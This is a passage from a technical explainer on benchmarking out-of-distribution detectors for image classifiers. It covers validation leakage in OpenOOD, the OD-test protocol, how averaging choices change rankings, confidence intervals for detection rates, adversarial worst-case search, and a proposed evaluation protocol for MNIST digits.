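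Some tuning is harmless. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant on OpenOOD's official validation data, this inflated the AUROC by less than 0.02 points on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100. However, the validation data aren't fully independent of the test data. OpenOOD takes them from OpenImage-O for ImageNet and from TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100, and both datasets also serve as test sets. Zhang and colleagues made sure that validation and test images show different classes, but images from one source can still share its style and processing.

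Detectors trained on outliers show a similar pattern. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100, the Outlier Exposure method had the best AUROC on near-OOD sets, 88.3%. On far-OOD sets it had 81.4%, while RotPred, which uses no outliers, had 88.4%. Zhang and colleagues explain that Outlier Exposure's training outliers resembled one of the near-OOD sets.

### Holding out more than images

A benchmark should at least use separate images for tuning and evaluation, as Monitizer does, so that a detector cannot memorise its test images. To measure how well tuning carries over to new distortions, the developer also has to hold out whole types of distortion, and similar types should stay on the same side of the split. Tuning on salt-and-pepper noise and testing on Gaussian noise is a weak test because the two are similar. The "extra" corruptions in ImageNet-C have the same problem, since they include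 speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which resemble several of the 15 main types.

For collected sets, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a protocol with three datasets, called OD-test:

1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the detector needs, on the ID dataset.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings by separating ID validation images from one OOD dataset.
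3. Measure accuracy on ID test images and a different OOD dataset, with equal weight on the two groups.
4. Repeat with every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

In the most telling example, an ordinary neural network was trained to tell the ID dataset from one OOD dataset. It was nearly perfect on those two, but on a third dataset its average accuracy was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Over 308 combinations of three datasets, ODIN did best of the detectors tested but stayed below 80%. These were 2018 detectors, so the protocol is more interesting today than the ranking.

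OD-test chooses a detector's threshold using one OOD dataset and measures its accuracy on another. This is a drawback for detectors whose threshold a developer would normally set on ID data alone, because they can lose accuracy when the threshold doesn't suit the second dataset, even if their scores rank the images well. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy would reveal this.

Shafaei and colleagues found that detectors with more freedom to fit the OOD data tended to look too good in tests with only two datasets. Lee and Kang add that the number of parameters mattered much less than whether the detector could tell which known class an image was close to. Enlarging a detector from 13 to about 540,000 parameters, while keeping its 13 input scores, changed its AUROC on new datasets by only 0.3 points. In one comparison, two detectors used the same distances to the 1,000 ImageNet class averages.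 The AUROC was inflated by 8.3 points when the distances came in a fixed order, which let the detector learn "close to the zebras", and by 3.1 points when they were sorted by size.

A developer can also apply the protocol across the two kinds of input, tuning the detector on generated inputs such as blurred images and testing it on collected inputs such as letters, or the reverse. If the detector does well in both directions, it probably hasn't just adapted to one source.

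### How the average changes the winner

Azeem and colleagues report results for each OOD class because a single average can be opaque and biased. The number of classes of each kind is enough to change the order of two detectors. Take two invented detectors. Detector A catches 80% of the inputs in every generated class and 60% in every collected set. Detector B catches 70% and 80%. Monitizer has eight generated classes, counting FGSM, but the number of collected sets depends on the ID dataset:

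| ID dataset | Generated classes | Collected sets | Average of A (invented) | Average of B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 5 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 3 | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 2 | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8 | 0 | 80.0% | 70.0% |

B wins on MNIST and A wins on the other three, although neither detector has changed. A wins whenever there are more than twice as many generated classes as collected sets. Someone who prefers A could therefore tilt the comparison toward it by adding a second type of blur as another generated class.

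Taking the mean of the two kinds' averages gives A 70% and B 75% wherever collected sets exist. This removes the effect of the counts but assumes that both kinds matter equally to the user. A camera on a factory line may get dirt on its lens every day but capture an unknown object once a year. Reporting the two averages side by side, along with the result for the worst class, is safer.

The same issue arises among collected sets. OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark has two near sets and four far ones. Lee and Kang's unfitted detector averages 80.7% over all six, but 79.7% when the near and far averages are weighted equally. Pooling all the images would be worse for ImageNet, where one set, SSB-hard, makes up 56% of the OOD images. The choice also affects results within a single set. According to PyTorch-OOD, its results for NINCO differ slightly from the published ones because Bitterwolf and colleagues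 averaged over the classes instead of pooling the images.

### How precise is a detection rate?

If a detector flags a share p of n test images, Monitizer can report the 95% confidence interval

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

In the MNIST experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs as the target, energy flagged 31% of the Japanese characters. The detection rates for collected sets in that experiment are all whole percentages, while those for generated inputs have decimals, which suggests that each collected set had only 100 images. If so, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.31 · 0.69 / 100), or about 9 points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. With 10,000 images, the margin would be 0.9 points.

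The formula doesn't work for measured rates of 0% or 100%. The box monitor flagged none of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the formula gives a margin of zero. But a monitor that flags 3% of such photographs would flag none of 100 about 5% of the time.

Generated inputs allow a more precise comparison because each has a clean twin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 900 of 10,000 clean digits and 1,000 of the same digits with noise added. If the two groups were unrelated, the difference of 1 percentage point would have a margin of error of 0.8 points. But the tester can also count the digits for which the result changed. If the detector flags 250 digits only with noise and 150 only without it, the margin is about 1.96 · √(250 + 150) / 10,000, or 0.4 points.

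Neither margin covers the differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each CIFAR-10 result. On near-OOD sets, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the runs, compared with 0.2 for nearest neighbours. A larger test set wouldn't reduce that variation. The margins also don't cover distortions or datasets that the tester didn't include.

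### Searching for the worst case

A detector can do well on every image in a test set and still fail on slight variations of those images. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) therefore search for the variation that a detector scores as most normal, a method they call Evaluation-via-Generation in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they varied images of house numbers and faces in three ways. The first rotates, moves, scales and slants an image. The second changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third uses a GAN trained on the OOD dataset to produce new images of the same type.

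Let z be the settings of a variation, g(z) the resulting image and f its suspicion score. The search draws settings with a probability proportional to

exp(−f(g(z)) / T),

so images that look normal to the detector come up more often. It moves through the settings in small random steps. It always accepts a step that lowers the score, and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so that it doesn't get stuck at the first weak spot. The image with the lowest score along the way goes into the test.

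The table shows AUROCs for four of the detectors, first on ordinary house numbers and then on the worst cases found:

| Detector | House numbers | Rotated, moved or slanted | Changed colours | GAN images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| SSD | 98.9% | 63.1% | 93.6% | 47.9% |

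On ordinary house numbers, the four detectors score within a point of each other, so the standard test can barely rank them. The search reveals large differences between them and shows where each is weak. Mahalanobis distance, for instance, accepts images with a pink or cyan tint.

These inputs combine the two kinds, because they are distorted versions of collected images. They have an advantage over distorted ID images because the detector should clearly flag them. Tilting a house number, for example, brings it no closer to being one of CIFAR-10's animals or vehicles.

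The search takes a lot of computation, though. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps for each detector and type of variation, so each detector had to score ten million images per type. At the speeds they report, that takes about half an hour for a simple softmax detector and about three days for CSI, not counting the time to generate the images. The results also describe the worst case rather than the usual one. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 17% on the worst GAN images but 99% on ordinary house numbers.

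Comparing detectors is also difficult because each gets its own test images. Outlier Exposure and CSI each detected the images that the other had missed, so one detector's failures can't serve as a fixed test set for all. Leakage may also partly explain CSI's good result. Its training used transformations similar to the rotations and colour changes in the test, and its AUROC fell to 48% on GAN images of faces.

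### A protocol for handwritten digits

Suppose a network trained on MNIST reads postcodes, and a clerk checks every input that a detector flags. The detector should flag misread digits and anything that isn't a digit, so flagging a distorted digit is correct only if the network misread it.

The developer trains the network on 50,000 of the 60,000 training images and keeps 10,000 for validation. Every detector gets a threshold that accepts 95% of the clean validation digits. The test inputs could be these:

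| Inputs | Kind | Settings | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred digits | generated | three strengths | tuning |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | collected | none | tuning |
| Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise | generated | three strengths each | test |
| Lower contrast, like faded ink | generated | three strengths | test |
| Rotation | generated | three angles, at most 45° | test |
| Inverted colours | generated | one setting | test |
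| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | collected | none | test |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | collected | without "O" and other letters that look like digits | test |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | collected | greyscale, 28×28 pixels | test |
| House numbers (SVHN) | collected | greyscale, 28×28 pixels | test, scored by the network's errors |

The three strengths lower the network's accuracy on validation digits by 2, 10 and 30 points. These values are arbitrary, but they make noise and fading comparable for this network. If a 45° rotation lowers accuracy by less than 30 points, the tester should stop there, before a "6" starts to look like a "9". The list leaves out higher contrast and brightness, which barely change an MNIST digit.

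The benchmark uses blur and clothing only for tuning and leaves their results out of the averages. If a detector has more than one or two settings, the developer should repeat the experiment with different tuning inputs, for example tuning on rotation and letters and testing on everything else. The noise inputs should always stay together, either all in tuning or all in testing. A detector that needs only a threshold doesn't need the tuning inputs.

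Each collected set should have at least 1,000 images, to keep the margin of error to about 3 points or less. Someone should look through the images and run a detector on an untrained network to check whether brightness or processing alone distinguishes the set from the in-distribution data. This is a risk for KMNIST and the letters, whose strokes may differ from MNIST's in thickness and position.

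For distorted digits, the number of errors the network makes limits how precisely the detector's catch rate can be measured. If the network is 98.7% accurate on clean digits, a 2-point drop in accuracy gives about 330 errors among 10,000 test images. If the detector catches half of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 5 points. A 10-point drop gives about 1,130 errors and reduces the margin to 3 points.

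For every distortion and strength, the results table should give the network's accuracy, the share of its wrong answers that the detector flagged, and the share of its correct answers that the detector flagged. The table should give the same three figures for house numbers. For the other collected sets, the detection rate is enough, since every answer the network gives is wrong. Each rate should have a margin of error and the number of images behind it, and the whole experiment should run on at least three separately trained networks. The tester can average the generated and collected results separately, and publish the distortion settings, the random seeds and the list of collected images so that others can repeat the test.

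If computing time remains, a small search for worst cases is a useful addition. Trying 200 random combinations of tilt, shift and size on each of 1,000 Japanese characters takes only 200,000 evaluations and may expose a weakness that didn't show up on the upright characters.
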